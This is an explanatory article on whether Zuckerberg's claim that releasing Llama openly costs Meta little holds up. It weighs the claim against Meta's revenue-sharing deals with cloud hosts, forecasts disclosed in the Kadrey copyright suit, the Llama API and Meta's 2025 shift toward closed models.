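# Zuckerberg's claim that releasing Llama openly costs Meta little, and Meta's later closed models

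## What Zuckerberg argued in 2023 and 2024

Llama is Meta's family of large language models, AI systems trained on huge quantities of text that can write, summarise, answer questions and produce code. Meta, which owns Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, introduced the first version in February 2023 and let anyone download the later ones for free. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's founder and chief executive, argued in 2023 and 2024 that the company could afford this because it did not make its money by selling access to models. In 2025 he began to talk about holding some models back, and in 2026 Meta introduced a new family, Muse, and kept part of it closed. Zuckerberg had made several versions of his earlier argument, and whether Meta's change broke with it depends on the version.

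### Weights, paid access and advertising

A language model consists mainly of its weights, the billions of numbers that it acquires in training and that determine what it writes in reply to a given text. Anyone who has the weights can run the model on their own machines, retrain it on their own data and build it into a product. A model is open-weight if the public can download its weights, usually under a licence, and closed if the developer keeps them private. Meta calls Llama "open source". The Open Source Initiative, which coined that phrase, objects because Llama comes with restrictions that ordinary open-source software lacks and because Meta does not publish the models' training data. Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, responded that nobody owns "these two English words", as the journalist Goldman reported in *How Mark Zuckerberg has fully rebuilt Meta around Llama*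 (2024).

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google generally keep the weights of their most advanced models private and sell controlled access to the models, as Fortune (2026) describes. In this arrangement, called API (application programming interface) access, the customer's software sends text over the internet to the developer's computers and receives the model's answer. The developer normally charges by the amount of text. A company that depends on these fees has a reason to keep its weights private, because any cloud provider could run a published model and undercut its prices.

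Meta earns almost all of its revenue from advertising. Its apps took in $133.0 billion in 2023, of which $131.9 billion came from ads, according to Meta's *Fourth Quarter 2023 Results Conference Call* (2024). In the third quarter of 2024, ads brought in $39.9 billion of the company's $40.6 billion in revenue, or about 98 per cent. Most of the rest came from headsets and glasses, and from businesses that pay to message customers on WhatsApp.

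### The statements in order

At first Meta offered LLaMA, as it then spelled the name, only to researchers. Fortune (2023) reported that the company was not yet using the model in its own products. The full model leaked online within weeks. According to Goldman, the demand for the leaked copies surprised Meta's leaders, who spent months debating whether to release the next version to everyone.

Zuckerberg gave an early business rationale on Meta's April 2023 earnings call, when an analyst asked what the company might do to promote open systems in AI. Rev's *Meta Platforms $META Q1 2023 Earnings Call Transcript* (2023) records him saying that "we're not selling a cloud computing service", and that companies that do sell one try to keep their software infrastructure proprietary. He named Google, Microsoft and Amazon as companies with different incentives. He said Meta would rather see the industry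 adopt its tools, since others would then improve them and sometimes drive down their cost. That answer contrasted Meta with cloud providers, but earlier on the call he had come closer to his later wording when he said that most companies training large language models had business models that led them to a closed approach.

Meta had released Llama 2 for commercial use by the call of 1 February 2024, and Zuckerberg raised the subject himself, saying he knew people had questions about how the company benefited. He said that openness improves the models and "doesn't remove differentiation from our products much", because turning a model into a product still takes a lot of work and other open models would be available anyway. He also expected scrutiny from outside developers to make the software safer and cheaper to run, and new ideas to be easier to absorb once other companies built on Meta's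 technology. Openness would also help with hiring, he said, because researchers like to work on systems that many people will use. He did not mention revenue from model access.

Zuckerberg made this argument in the open letter "Open Source AI is the Path Forward", which he published on 23 July 2024 together with Llama 3.1. Meta said the largest Llama 3.1 model was on a level with the best closed models. Zuckerberg wrote that selling access to AI models "isn't our business model". He concluded, in a sentence Goldman quotes, that releasing Llama openly "doesn't undercut our revenue, sustainability, or ability to invest in research" as it would for closed providers.

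Zuckerberg did not repeat the letter's sentence about the business model when he discussed the letter with analysts eight days later. He came closest when replying to an analyst who observed that Meta has no public cloud. In Meta's *Second Quarter 2024 Results Conference Call* (2024), he explains that Llama grows more valuable to Meta when outsiders build tools for it, so the company does not "need to necessarily build a cloud and sell it directly" for the strategy to pay. He was claiming only that Meta can do without that business, which is weaker than the letter's claim that Meta is not in it. In October, in Meta's *Third Quarter 2024 Results Conference Call* (2024), he again called openness "good business for us", this time citing outside improvements and cheaper computing.

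### What the argument assumes

Together, these statements amount to a comparison of what Meta would lose and gain by releasing Llama openly. The letter's line about access revenue covers only one possible loss, which Meta did not face because it did not sell access to its models. This premise also most clearly sets Meta apart from OpenAI, since a closed developer could hope for many of the same gains from openness but would have to give up its income from selling access.

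A release could also hurt Meta by helping competitors, and Zuckerberg relied on two further assumptions to discount this risk. The first is that the model is only part of what makes Meta's products appealing. A rival that downloads Llama does not get Instagram's users, the data they generate or the years of work that tie the model into the apps. Meta had long published its general infrastructure while keeping its product code private, and he treated Llama as infrastructure. The second assumption is that competing models are close behind. He told the Dwarkesh Podcast in April 2024 that with other competitive models around, Meta was not "giving away some kind of crazy advantage", and he made the same point in the letter. This assumption would fail if Meta pulled clearly ahead, because every release would then give its lead to competitors.

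The most concrete gain was a lower cost of running models. Zuckerberg expected Meta to spend tens of billions of dollars, perhaps a hundred billion or more, on AI over time, so an outsider who found a way to run the models 10 per cent more cheaply would save it billions. By October 2024 he was saying that the chipmakers Nvidia and AMD were tuning their hardware to run Llama well. Independent researchers were also testing their ideas on Llama and publishing the results in a form that Meta could easily fold into its own products.

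Of the gains he described, Zuckerberg spoke with most feeling about independence. Apple and Google control the phones on which people use Meta's apps, and he complained to the podcast's host, Dwarkesh Patel, that Apple had at times refused to let Meta launch a feature. He did not want a few sellers of closed models to gain the same power over AI. That is a reason for Meta to build its own model, but it could have done so without releasing the weights. The argument supports release only if, as he claimed on the July 2024 call, a model is part of an ecosystem of tools, chips and integrations that no company can develop alone. In that case, a model that only Meta used would gradually fall behind. Patrick Wendell, a co-founder of the data company Databricks, gave Goldman a blunter explanation, that Meta was giving the technology away so that no competitor could gain a monopoly over it.

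Zuckerberg's claim was about the extra cost of publishing a model that Meta was going to build for its own apps anyway. He did not say that Llama was cheap to build. In Meta's *First Quarter 2024 Results Conference Call* (2024), he warned analysts that investment would grow meaningfully before the new AI products earned much. In July he told them that Llama 4 would probably need almost ten times the computing that Llama 3 had used. In February 2024 Meta forecast capital spending of $30–37 billion for the year, and by October the range was $38–40 billion. Those sums cover all its servers and data centres, including the ones that rank posts and target ads, so they don't measure what Llama cost.

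### Lost and forgone revenue

An invented example shows what the letter's sentence covers. Suppose a lab sells $1 billion of API access a year and then publishes its weights. Other companies run free copies, and 30 per cent of the lab's sales go to them. The lab has lost $300 million of revenue that it used to have. A second firm has never sold access. It publishes an equally good model and loses nothing, since 30 per cent of zero is zero. Yet perhaps it could have kept the weights and built an API business worth $400 million a year. If so, the release has cost it some or all of that, and the cost will never appear in its accounts. The $300 million is lost revenue and the $400 million is forgone revenue. (Both figures overstate the damage to profit, because serving customers takes computers and staff.)

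When Zuckerberg wrote in his letter that openness did not undercut Meta's revenue, he meant revenue Meta already had, and the accounts support him on that. It is harder to tell whether Meta gave up revenue it could have earned, a concern people inside the company had raised before the letter. Goldman reports that one objection in the 2023 debate over Llama 2 was that customers who got used to a free product might never pay for one. Zuckerberg himself told analysts in April 2024 that there were several ways to build "a massive business" on AI, including letting people pay for bigger models and more computing power. He may well have been thinking of people who use Meta's assistant rather than software developers. A company can also charge for a service while publishing the weights underneath it, although competition from others running the same weights limits the price. Zuckerberg also told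 Patel that large cloud companies reselling Llama should share their revenue with Meta, though he did not know how significant the sums would be.

How much revenue Meta gave up by releasing Llama openly depends on how good its models were. Zuckerberg himself described Llama 2 as a generation behind the frontier, meaning the most capable models of the day, and Meta would have struggled to win paying customers from OpenAI with a closed version. It therefore probably gave up little revenue in 2023. That amount would grow as Llama improved, even if Meta still sold no access and its accounts still showed no loss.

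### Doubts at the time

Abhishek Nagaraj, who teaches at UC Berkeley's Haas School of Business, told Goldman in November 2024 that the benefit to Meta of open-sourcing Llama was "the big puzzle" and that the policy was "hard to justify" in purely economic terms. *Mark Zuckerberg, AI's 'open source' evangelist* (2024), an explainer in The Star, mentions other doubters, who thought Meta had come late to AI and wanted to open up the field with a free model. On that view, openness suits a company that is behind and would appeal to it less if it caught up.

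Zuckerberg had answered this kind of scepticism before Nagaraj spoke, by citing Meta's own history. The company had published the designs of its servers, network switches and data centres through the Open Compute Project. Suppliers standardised on those designs, volumes rose and prices fell, and Zuckerberg said this had saved Meta billions of dollars. He also cited PyTorch, Meta's free software for building AI models, which engineers across the industry have improved. These precedents show that Meta can profit from giving away technology it does not want to sell, but they are weaker evidence about Llama. Cheaper servers benefit Meta directly because it buys so many, and Zuckerberg gave no comparable figure for what outside work on Llama had saved. Meta's competitors did not make their living by selling access to software like PyTorch. By 2024 several companies were making theirs by selling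 access to language models, so Meta had a potential business to give up by releasing Llama openly.

Some outsiders accepted his case. Shweta Khajuria, an analyst at Wolfe Research, called the release of Llama "a stroke of genius". She thought thousands of outside developers had helped Meta catch up with its rivals, and she expected Meta to make money later from subscriptions, advertising and business messaging, which is consistent with the letter's reasoning. Zuckerberg knew that many investors were unconvinced. In the Patel interview he compared them to Romans who could imagine peace only as a pause between wars. He said they assumed that an open release must be "the temporary time between which you're making things proprietary".

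### Forecasts, safety and reservations

Zuckerberg made two testable predictions in the letter. He expected Llama models to become the most advanced in the industry from 2025, and he thought most developers would begin to rely mainly on open-source models with the release of Llama 3.1. On the July call he was more cautious about the first, saying that Meta was "aiming" for Llama 4 to be the most advanced model of the following year. Goldman's reporting gave some support for optimism. She put Llama downloads at more than 600 million, and Nathan Lambert of the Allen Institute for AI told her that over 90 per cent of the open models in use derived from Llama. Neither figure, however, measures how much of all AI use had moved to open models.

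The forecast that Llama would take the lead also fits poorly with the premise that releasing a model gives away little because rivals are close. Both could be true if the lead were narrow and brief.

He also argued in the letter that open models would be safer. He said more people could inspect them for unintended faults, and large institutions with strong models would keep smaller bad actors from deliberately misusing them. Meta had made the point about inspection when it released Llama 2, telling Fortune (2023) that outside developers would stress-test the models and find problems fast. Ilya Sutskever, then chief scientist of OpenAI, disagreed and predicted that within a few years everyone would see that open-sourcing AI was "just not wise". Patel pressed Zuckerberg on the risk that anyone with the weights could retrain a model to remove its safeguards, then ask it for help with a biological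 weapon. Zuckerberg granted that this was an issue. His main analogy was computer security, where defenders with better AI can find and patch holes first, but he admitted he did not know whether everything works that way. He worried more about an untrustworthy government or company having an AI far stronger than anyone else's.

His support for openness was conditional from the start. On the April 2023 call he said that not everything Meta did would be open, though he was referring mainly to its products. In January 2024 he announced that Meta aimed to build general intelligence and, as VentureBeat quotes him, to "open source it responsibly". Beebom's *Meta is Working to Achieve AGI* quotes him as saying he would lean towards openness "for as long as it makes sense" and as long as it was safe and responsible. He put it most plainly to Patel, saying "I haven't committed to releasing every single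 thing that we do." He said Meta would not release a model if there were a qualitative change in what the models could do and Meta judged the release irresponsible. He declined to say in advance what such a change would look like.

Zuckerberg also set a commercial condition for open release in the interview. Patel asked whether Meta would give away an entirely safe model that had cost $10 billion to develop. "As long as it's helping us then yeah," Zuckerberg said, adding that Meta would have to evaluate the question as time went on. He later said that if the model became "more of the product itself", the economics of releasing it would be trickier, because Meta would be turning its own product into a commodity. He did not think the industry had reached that point in April 2024.

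## Revenue sharing with the companies that host Llama

A year before Zuckerberg wrote that selling access to AI models was not Meta's business, Meta reserved the right to charge the largest companies for using Llama. The Llama 2 licence, issued in July 2023, let most businesses use the model commercially for free. But a company whose products had more than 700 million monthly users when the model came out had to ask Meta for a separate licence, which Meta could refuse or grant on its own terms.

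The clause applies to companies with more than 700 million users, whatever they do with the model. Microsoft and Google are far above that threshold. The clause also covers any social network or phone maker with that many users, even if it only wants Llama for its own apps. A start-up that runs Llama on rented machines and charges customers for the answers is far below the threshold, so under this clause it owes Meta nothing however much it earns. A company that passed 700 million users after Llama 2's release date did not need a separate licence for that model either. Meta could use such a clause to keep a free model away from its biggest rivals or to earn money from cloud companies, and Zuckerberg gave investors the second explanation.

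### What Zuckerberg told investors in July 2023

Meta held its quarterly call with analysts on 26 July, about a week after releasing Llama 2. Eric Sheridan of Goldman Sachs asked whether the model and a new partnership with Microsoft to distribute it might make Meta more of a supplier to businesses. Zuckerberg first described the benefits he expected from outside developers, such as quantization, which stores a model's weights less precisely so that it runs on smaller machines. People had already done this with the first Llama. He then said Meta had chosen to work with Microsoft because Meta had no public cloud of its own, and "this isn't about us getting into that".

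Zuckerberg brought up the licence clause himself, according to the transcript of Meta's *Second Quarter 2023 Results Conference Call* (2023). He said it required the largest companies, "specifically ones that are going to have public cloud offerings", to make a business arrangement with Meta, and he named Microsoft, Amazon and Google. If companies like these were going to resell Llama, he said, Meta ought to get "some portion of the revenue". He said Meta had started making such deals "a little bit". He did not expect them to bring in a large amount in the near term, but hoped they could "be something" over the long term.

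Susan Li, Meta's chief financial officer, then clarified that Meta did not expect Llama to result in "a separate topline enterprise revenue line", meaning sales to businesses listed separately in its results. Her remark lowered expectations but was consistent with what Zuckerberg had said, because Meta could collect a percentage from a few cloud companies and still have no enterprise business worth reporting separately.

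### What the copyright suit disclosed

Few further details of these deals became public until 2025, when they emerged in the lawsuit Kadrey v. Meta. Richard Kadrey and other authors had sued Meta in July 2023, accusing it of training Llama on pirated copies of their books. The case depended largely on fair use, the American doctrine that permits some copying without the owner's consent. A commercial purpose counts against a fair use defence, so the authors' lawyers had good reason to look for evidence that Meta made money from Llama.

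The Kadrey plaintiffs asked for partial summary judgment, a ruling on part of the case without a trial, on 10 March 2025, according to Debevoise's *Anthropic and Meta Decisions on Fair Use* (2025). Judge Vince Chhabria then ordered them to refile their brief with most of the redactions removed, according to *Kadrey plaintiffs file unredacted version of brief for summary judgment against Meta* (2025), a post on Chat GPT Is Eating the World, a blog that follows AI copyright cases. The Daily Star's *Meta's Llama AI generates revenue through cloud hosting deals, lawsuit reveals* dates the less redacted filing to 19 March and quotes its statement that Meta "shares a percentage of the revenue" that hosting companies earn by providing access to Llama.

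The lawyers did not disclose which hosts pay, what percentage they pay or how much money Meta has received. The Daily Star lists hosts that Meta had publicly named, including Microsoft's Azure, Google Cloud, Amazon's AWS, Nvidia, Databricks, Groq, Dell and Snowflake, but being on the list isn't evidence that a company pays. The 700-million-user clause gives Meta leverage over Microsoft, Google and Amazon but not over a smaller specialist like Groq, so if a host of that size agreed to share revenue, Meta must have offered it something beyond the free licence.

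Kyle Wiggers reported the disclosure in TechCrunch on 21 March and compared it with Zuckerberg's letter of July 2024. Three weeks later, a group of law professors cited his report in a court filing, *Amicus Brief of Copyright Law Professors* (Atkinson, Barnett, Brauneis and colleagues, 2025). They argued that Meta built Llama to make a profit, and identified the revenue-sharing agreements as the only source of income from it that outsiders could be sure of. In copyright law, even modest income helps to show that a use is commercial, but whether selling access is Meta's business model depends much more on the amount.

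In a lawsuit brought by authors, Meta told the court that it hoped one day to recoup its investment in Llama. The *Plaintiffs' Reply to Motion for Partial Summary Judgment* (2025), filed on 14 April, quotes that statement and calls it a euphemism. It cites Meta's own forecasts of what its generative AI products would earn by 2035, although the numbers were still redacted.

### Meta's internal estimates

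On 29 April, Chhabria (2025), in *Order on Sealing Requests*, refused to keep Meta's spending on generative AI and its revenue estimates secret. He gave both sides until the next afternoon to refile, and the numbers became public at the end of the month. But he let Meta withhold the names of companies it was partnering or negotiating with, so the unsealed briefs did not establish who was paying for Llama.

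In June 2024, a month before Zuckerberg's letter, Meta estimated that generative AI would bring in more than $2 billion in 2025, according to Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *Meta forecasts AI will rake in $460B to $1.4 trillion in revenues* (2025). The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Denying the Plaintiffs' Motion for Partial Summary Judgment* (2025) gives estimates of $2–3 billion for 2025 and $460 billion to $1.4 trillion over the following ten years. Maxwell Pritt, a lawyer for the plaintiff authors, later told a Senate subcommittee in *Written Answers to Questions for the Record* (2025) that Meta had called the $460 billion forecast the "Base Case" and the $1.4 trillion forecast the "GenAI Wins Case".

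These forecasts probably cover Meta's total revenue from generative AI, not just what Llama itself would earn. Chhabria described them that way in his ruling's account of the facts, but some pages later he wrote that Meta expected Llama to generate the $460 billion to $1.4 trillion. The plaintiffs' lawyers attributed the revenue to Meta's generative AI products in general, even though they had good reason to attach the largest possible sum to Llama. B2B News' *Meta projects generative AI revenue to hit $1.4 trillion by 2035* (2025) notes that the filings don't clearly define such a product. The category could include an AI assistant that carries advertising, paid subscriptions and tools for businesses, as well as payments from hosts.

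The estimates show that Meta expected billions of dollars from AI within eighteen months and perhaps hundreds of billions later, but they do not show that it was planning to rely on access fees when Zuckerberg wrote the letter. If Meta could have earned an extra sum equal to 5 per cent of the base case by keeping its weights private and selling access, the forgone revenue would have been $23 billion over the decade. Nobody outside Meta knows whether 5 per cent is close to right, and the public documents include no estimate of what sales of access to a closed Llama might have earned.

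TechStory reports that Meta's "GenAI" budget was over $900 million in 2024 and that the company expected it to pass $1 billion in 2025. The authors' lawyers put the spending at tens of billions of dollars a year in their April brief. Both can be true, because a $900 million budget can include only a small part of the $38–40 billion that Meta was spending on data centres and chips in 2024. The forecast revenue of $2–3 billion would more than cover the GenAI budget, but it would cover less than a tenth of the spending on data centres and chips.

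Chhabria ruled for Meta on the training of Llama in June 2025. He accepted that Meta had developed the model for commercial reasons, even though it licensed Llama for free, but did not think this decided the matter, because Meta's purpose in using the books was so different from the books' own. He faulted the authors for presenting no evidence that Llama's output would flood the market for their work. The suit continues over whether Meta also distributed pirated books while downloading them, and AI Law Wiki's *Kadrey v Meta Platforms Inc* (2026) lists a hearing for 25 February 2027.

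### Whether the deals contradict the letter

The March filing showed Meta taking a percentage of access sales, which could fairly have surprised anyone who had read only the letter. Investors had less reason to be surprised, because Zuckerberg had announced the practice to them almost twenty months earlier and named the companies he had in mind. He repeated in his April 2024 interview with Patel that large clouds should share what they earned from Llama. The filing added confirmation that Meta had carried out the plan.

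Meta has not published how much it receives from the companies that host Llama, so one can only estimate how much they would have to sell for Meta's share to make a visible difference to its revenue. Meta reported revenue of $164.5 billion for 2024, and 1 per cent of that is about $1.65 billion. If hosts gave Meta 20 per cent of what they earn from Llama, which is purely an assumption, they would need to sell roughly $8.2 billion of Llama services a year for Meta's share to reach 1 per cent of its revenue. At 10 per cent, they would need to sell about $16.5 billion, and at 40 per cent about $4.1 billion.

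Meta's accounts also give a rough upper limit on the hosts' payments. If Meta booked them as revenue, they were part of its roughly $0.7 billion of non-advertising revenue in the third quarter of 2024, which also included headsets, glasses and paid messaging. Nearly all of Meta's share is profit because the hosts buy and run the computers, so each dollar from them is worth more to Meta than a dollar of ordinary sales. Even so, access fees were not Meta's main source of income in 2024, so the letter was accurate if "business model" means how a company makes most of its money.

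On a stricter reading, the deals do count against the letter. A developer that takes a percentage whenever a cloud company sells access to its model is earning money from access, even if another company makes the sale, and is partly in that business however small the percentage. Zuckerberg said in 2023 that he hoped the income would grow. On this reading, a more careful version of his sentence in the letter would have said that Meta earned a little from access and did not depend on it.

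The deals are weaker evidence against his further claim that openness does not undercut Meta's revenue. If a free release encourages more companies to build on Llama, some will use it through Microsoft or Amazon, and Meta's income from those hosts will increase.

Meta can collect revenue from only some uses of Llama. A customer who finds a large cloud too expensive can use a small host that owes Meta nothing, or download the weights and run the model in-house. Competition from both options limits what the large clouds can charge, and therefore what Meta earns from its percentage. Meta's revenue from the large clouds depends on the exception in its licence. If Meta had kept the weights private, it could have charged for every use, though fewer people might have used the model. The revenue-sharing deals are thus some evidence that customers would pay for access to Llama, and that Meta was giving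 up at least some revenue by letting others have it for free.

### The Llama API and the cost of training

Meta held LlamaCon, its first conference for AI developers, on the day Chhabria issued his unsealing order. Huang (2025) reported in The Information article *Meta Plays Catch-Up, But Is It Working?* that Meta previewed an API for Llama at the conference. TechStory describes the API as a way for businesses to customise and evaluate the models.

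The API that Meta previewed in April 2025 is harder to reconcile with the earlier statements than revenue sharing is. When a cloud company resells Llama, Meta collects a percentage of the revenue. With its own API, Meta deals with developers directly and can charge them as OpenAI does. Zuckerberg had told investors in 2023 that a public cloud was something "we aren't planning on building out", and a year later that Meta's strategy did not require one. An API for a single family of models is much narrower than a public cloud, and this one was only a preview. Llama's weights also remained available, so any host could offer the same model for less. Still, the API gave Meta a direct means of selling access, which it had lacked when Zuckerberg wrote the letter.

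The Llama API's terms of service also used to contain a limit of 700 million monthly users, which shut out the largest platforms. Meta removed the limit on 9 July 2026, when it renamed the service the Meta Model API and extended the terms to its other models, according to ConductAtlas' *Meta — Llama API Terms of Service* (2026), a record of changes to companies' published terms. Such a limit makes sense for weights that anyone can download, because without it the biggest companies could take the model and pay nothing. But for a service that Meta runs and can charge for, it mostly excludes large customers.

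The Information also reported in April 2025, citing unnamed sources, that Meta had asked large cloud companies, including Microsoft and Amazon, to help pay for training Llama. If the report is accurate, Meta wanted help with the cost of building the model, which Zuckerberg's argument had set aside. Meta could want that help and still believe that releasing the finished model costs it little. But the request would fit poorly with the idea that Llama's benefits to Meta's own products were enough to justify the whole expense.

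Zuckerberg was also looking for income closer to Meta's usual business. TechStory reports that on the company's earnings call the day after LlamaCon, he suggested that the Meta AI assistant might one day show advertisements or offer a paid premium version. Neither plan involves selling developers access to the model, and both would fit the reasoning of the letter. They would also make the model a larger part of a product that Meta charges for, and he had told Patel that giving the model away would become harder to justify in that situation.

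## Meta's 2025 signals that it might keep its best models closed

Meta announced Llama 4 in April 2025 in three versions, called Scout, Maverick and Behemoth. Zuckerberg had predicted that Llama would become the industry's most advanced family of models that year, but Llama 4 "fell significantly behind" its rivals, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). Wagner and Griffin (2025), in *Inside Meta's gamble on monetizable AI tech*, report that it disappointed Zuckerberg.

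Behemoth was by far the largest of the three, with 2 trillion weights, according to Analytics India Magazine. Meta had announced it but not released it, and by mid-May the press was reporting a delay (Nusca, 2025, *Why Meta reportedly delayed its Behemoth AI model rollout*). Meta later abandoned the model after disappointing tests, Notebookcheck reports.

Zuckerberg responded by rebuilding Meta's AI staff. On 30 June he put its AI groups into a new organisation, Meta Superintelligence Labs, and made Alexandr Wang its head and Meta's first chief AI officer, according to Fortune (2025). Wang had run Scale AI, a company that labels training data, and joined Meta as part of its $14.3 billion investment in Scale. Zuckerberg also recruited researchers from rival labs, offering some of them hundreds of millions of dollars over several years. Their goal was to build superintelligence, which Meta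 defines as AI that surpasses human intelligence in every way.

### The reported talks of July 2025

Two weeks after the reorganisation, the New York Times reported that Wang and a few other leaders of the new labs had discussed abandoning Behemoth and developing a closed model instead. Investing.com summarised the story in *Meta's superintelligence lab considers shift to closed AI model* (2025). The talks were preliminary and any change would need Zuckerberg's approval, according to a longer extract in Slashdot's *Meta's Superintelligence Lab Considers Shift To Closed AI Model*.

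The leaders were discussing two separate decisions. Meta had good reason to drop Behemoth if the model was poor, whatever it thought about openness. Keeping the successor's weights private would have changed Meta's policy, but as of mid-July nobody at the company had announced such a change.

A Meta spokesperson told the Times that the company's position on open source was "unchanged". The spokesperson said that Meta would keep releasing leading open models, but that it had not released everything in the past and expected to train "a mix of open and closed models going forward". The technology writer M.G. Siegler quotes the full statement in *Open Source AI was the Path Forward* and rejects it, arguing that a closed model from the new labs would be a massive change from the strategy Zuckerberg had set out a year earlier.

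### What Zuckerberg said on 30 July

Zuckerberg twice discussed open-sourcing Meta's AI on 30 July 2025. That morning he published a short letter, *Personal Superintelligence*, about giving everyone an AI that knows them well and helps them pursue their own goals. He contrasted this with the aim he attributed to unnamed others in the industry, which was to direct superintelligence centrally towards automating all valuable work. He wrote that the benefits of superintelligence should be shared as broadly as possible, but that it would raise "novel safety concerns", so Meta would have to be rigorous about reducing the risks and "careful about what we choose to open source".

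Zuckerberg did not say that Meta would close any particular model, and he gave no commercial reason for caution. Several journalists nevertheless read the sentence as a retreat from open release. SiliconANGLE (2025) called it a pullback, and Nolan (2025), in *Zuckerberg says Meta needs to be 'careful about what we choose to open-source'*, presented it alongside Zuckerberg's 2024 statement that releasing Llama did not undercut Meta's revenue.

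That afternoon, JPMorgan analyst Doug Anmuth asked Zuckerberg whether his thinking on open source had changed as Meta pursued superintelligence and sought greater returns on its spending. According to the transcript of Meta's *Second Quarter 2025 Results Conference Call* (2025), he answered that he didn't think "our thinking has particularly changed on this". He said Meta had always released some models and kept others back, and that he expected it to keep doing both and to remain a leader in open models.

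He then described two trends that might lead Meta to withhold a model. Some models were becoming so large that few outsiders could practically use them, and Meta would "wrestle with" whether sharing them was productive or "primarily helping competitors". He also expected "a whole different set of safety concerns" as AI approached real superintelligence. His letter had mentioned only safety, and he added the commercial reason when speaking to investors.

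### Large models and competitors

The concern about size is commercial. In 2024 Zuckerberg expected Meta to benefit when outsiders improved Llama and found cheaper ways to run it, but fewer people can do that work on a model that needs a lot of hardware. Stored at one byte per weight, Behemoth would occupy about 2,000 gigabytes, which would fill 25 AI chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each. The largest Llama 3.1 model, with 405 billion weights, would fit on six. A university group might have six chips available, but the organisations that can easily spare 25 or more are disproportionately large technology companies, some of which compete with Meta.

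This argument leaves out hosts such as Microsoft and Amazon, which developers can pay to run the model if they cannot afford the chips. A very large model might even lead customers to use hosts that share their revenue with Meta instead of running Llama themselves. Developers can also use a large model's answers to train a smaller one, a technique called distillation, and so benefit from a model they could not afford to run every day.

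In 2024 Zuckerberg had played down the risk of helping competitors because they already had comparable models. By that reasoning, a release should have helped them even less in July 2025, when Llama had fallen behind. His new worry makes more sense for the models he hoped to build next. He told analysts on the same call that Meta was working on a generation of models that would "push the frontier in the next year or so". If Meta succeeded, rivals could learn more from the weights.

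Competitors that trail Meta could also gain from a release. Siegler suggests that Meta did not foresee that other developers would distill Llama into better models, and names the Chinese company DeepSeek as a possible example. Siegler also quotes the Times, which credited Meta's open code with helping DeepSeek build its chatbot. Neither account establishes how much DeepSeek gained, and Zuckerberg did not mention the company in his answer to Anmuth.

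In giving the commercial reason, Zuckerberg was therefore mostly applying a condition he had already set when he told Patel that Meta would keep releasing models as long as doing so helped Meta. In 2025 he added that releasing a model might stop helping if the model grew too big for most outsiders to improve. He did not say this had already happened, and he named no model that Meta would withhold for that reason.

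### Superintelligence and safety

Zuckerberg's other reason is risk, which is in tension with the argument in his July 2024 letter that open models would be safer. In 2025 he did not explain why that argument would fail for superintelligence. Arguably, defenders would need access to the best models more than ever if attackers had them too.

Possible answers are that an AI that can improve itself might become dangerous faster than outsiders could inspect it, and that Meta could not recall the weights once people had downloaded them. Zuckerberg opened the 2025 letter by writing that Meta had begun to see "glimpses of our AI systems improving themselves", though he did not connect this to his warning about open source. In the modest example he gave analysts, teams at Meta had adapted Llama 4 to build agents (AI programs that carry out tasks on their own) that helped improve Facebook's algorithm.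 He said they were doing this in low volume and he wasn't sure the result had contributed much to the quarter's earnings. Meta had also already published the weights of the Llama 4 models it released, so the example was little evidence that it now had something too dangerous to share.

However, he had told Patel that a qualitative change in what models could do might stop a release. Superintelligence would surely be such a change, but in July 2025 he said only that it was "in sight", so he was anticipating the change and not claiming that a model had achieved it. His new position contradicts the 2024 safety argument only if he meant that argument to cover AI of any strength, and what he told Patel suggests he did not.

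### Whether his thinking had changed

Zuckerberg had stated his reservations before Llama 4's disappointing reception, so he can't have invented them in 2025 to excuse a retreat from open releases. This is the best evidence for his claim of continuity. Meta also had no closed flagship model at the time of the call, and he told analysts the company was making good progress on Llama 4.1 and 4.2.

The case against him is that withholding a company's most capable model is a different policy from withholding product code or an occasional experiment. His April 2023 caveat was mainly about products, and since Llama 2, Meta had normally released its main language models openly, including the largest and most capable. Zuckerberg gave Anmuth no example of a comparable model that Meta had withheld.

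His promise to keep sharing "leading open source models" also leaves the question open. The phrase could mean models that lead the whole industry, or only the best of those that anyone can download. Under the narrower meaning, Meta could keep its best model closed and release a weaker one without breaking the promise. Siegler had predicted in July that Meta would do roughly this, releasing older and smaller models while keeping the most advanced private, and noted that Google already did the same. After the letter came out, Siegler called it "a huge mentality shift".

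Zuckerberg's claim seems to describe his principles fairly but to mislead about what Meta was likely to do. In 2024 he treated open release as the norm and described exceptions that might arise one day. By July 2025 he was telling investors that two of those exceptions were getting closer, and a Meta spokesperson had already said the company expected to train closed models.

Zuckerberg's 2024 reservation about models that become "more of the product itself" was also becoming relevant, although he did not mention it. In 2025 he was promising a personal superintelligence, which people would use directly, and Meta's assistant already had more than a billion monthly users. He told analysts that people used the assistant more whenever Meta improved its model. A competitor with the model's weights would still lack Instagram's users, but it would have a larger part of what made the assistant attractive.

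### The business model in July 2025

In the letter and on the call, Zuckerberg did not withdraw the premise that selling access to models was not Meta's business. His reasons for withholding models, safety and the risk of helping competitors, could apply whether or not Meta wanted to sell access.

Meta's accounts still supported the premise that its business did not depend on selling access to its models. Ads brought in $46.6 billion of its $47.5 billion in revenue in the second quarter of 2025, or about 98 per cent, the same share as in the third quarter of 2024. Zuckerberg listed five ways AI could help the business: better advertising, more engaging apps, business messaging, the Meta AI assistant and devices such as glasses. He did not include selling developers access to models, even though Meta had previewed its Llama API three months earlier.

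Justin Post of Bank of America asked whether Meta might let outsiders use its growing computing capacity. Susan Li replied that "at present, we're not really thinking about external use cases on the infrastructure". She also said generative AI would not be "a meaningful driver of revenue this year or next year". That is compatible with Meta's internal 2024 estimate of $2–3 billion in generative AI revenue for 2025, since even $3 billion is less than 2 per cent of Meta's 2024 revenue. Later in the call, Zuckerberg said Meta could earn a much higher return by using its chips to serve its own customers than by renting them out.

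But Meta was under growing pressure to earn money from AI. It expected capital spending of $66–72 billion in 2025, about $30 billion more than the year before, and a similarly large increase in 2026. Li said Meta could measure strong returns on its spending on ranking posts and choosing ads, but on generative AI it was "much, much earlier on the return curve". Zuckerberg called the spending a massive bet and wanted whatever Meta built to improve its products.

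### The Avocado reports

Bloomberg's *Inside Meta's Tilt From Open Source Toward Make-Money AI Model* reported on 10 December 2025 that Zuckerberg was turning the company's attention to a model that customers would pay to use. The model, codenamed Avocado, was due in the spring of 2026 and "may be launched" as a closed model to which Meta could sell access. Bloomberg attributed this to unnamed people familiar with the plans. The fuller version of Wagner and Griffin's story, which the Los Angeles Times printed two days later, adds that Wang favoured closed models and that Zuckerberg was spending much of his time with TBD Lab, the group of new recruits building Avocado.

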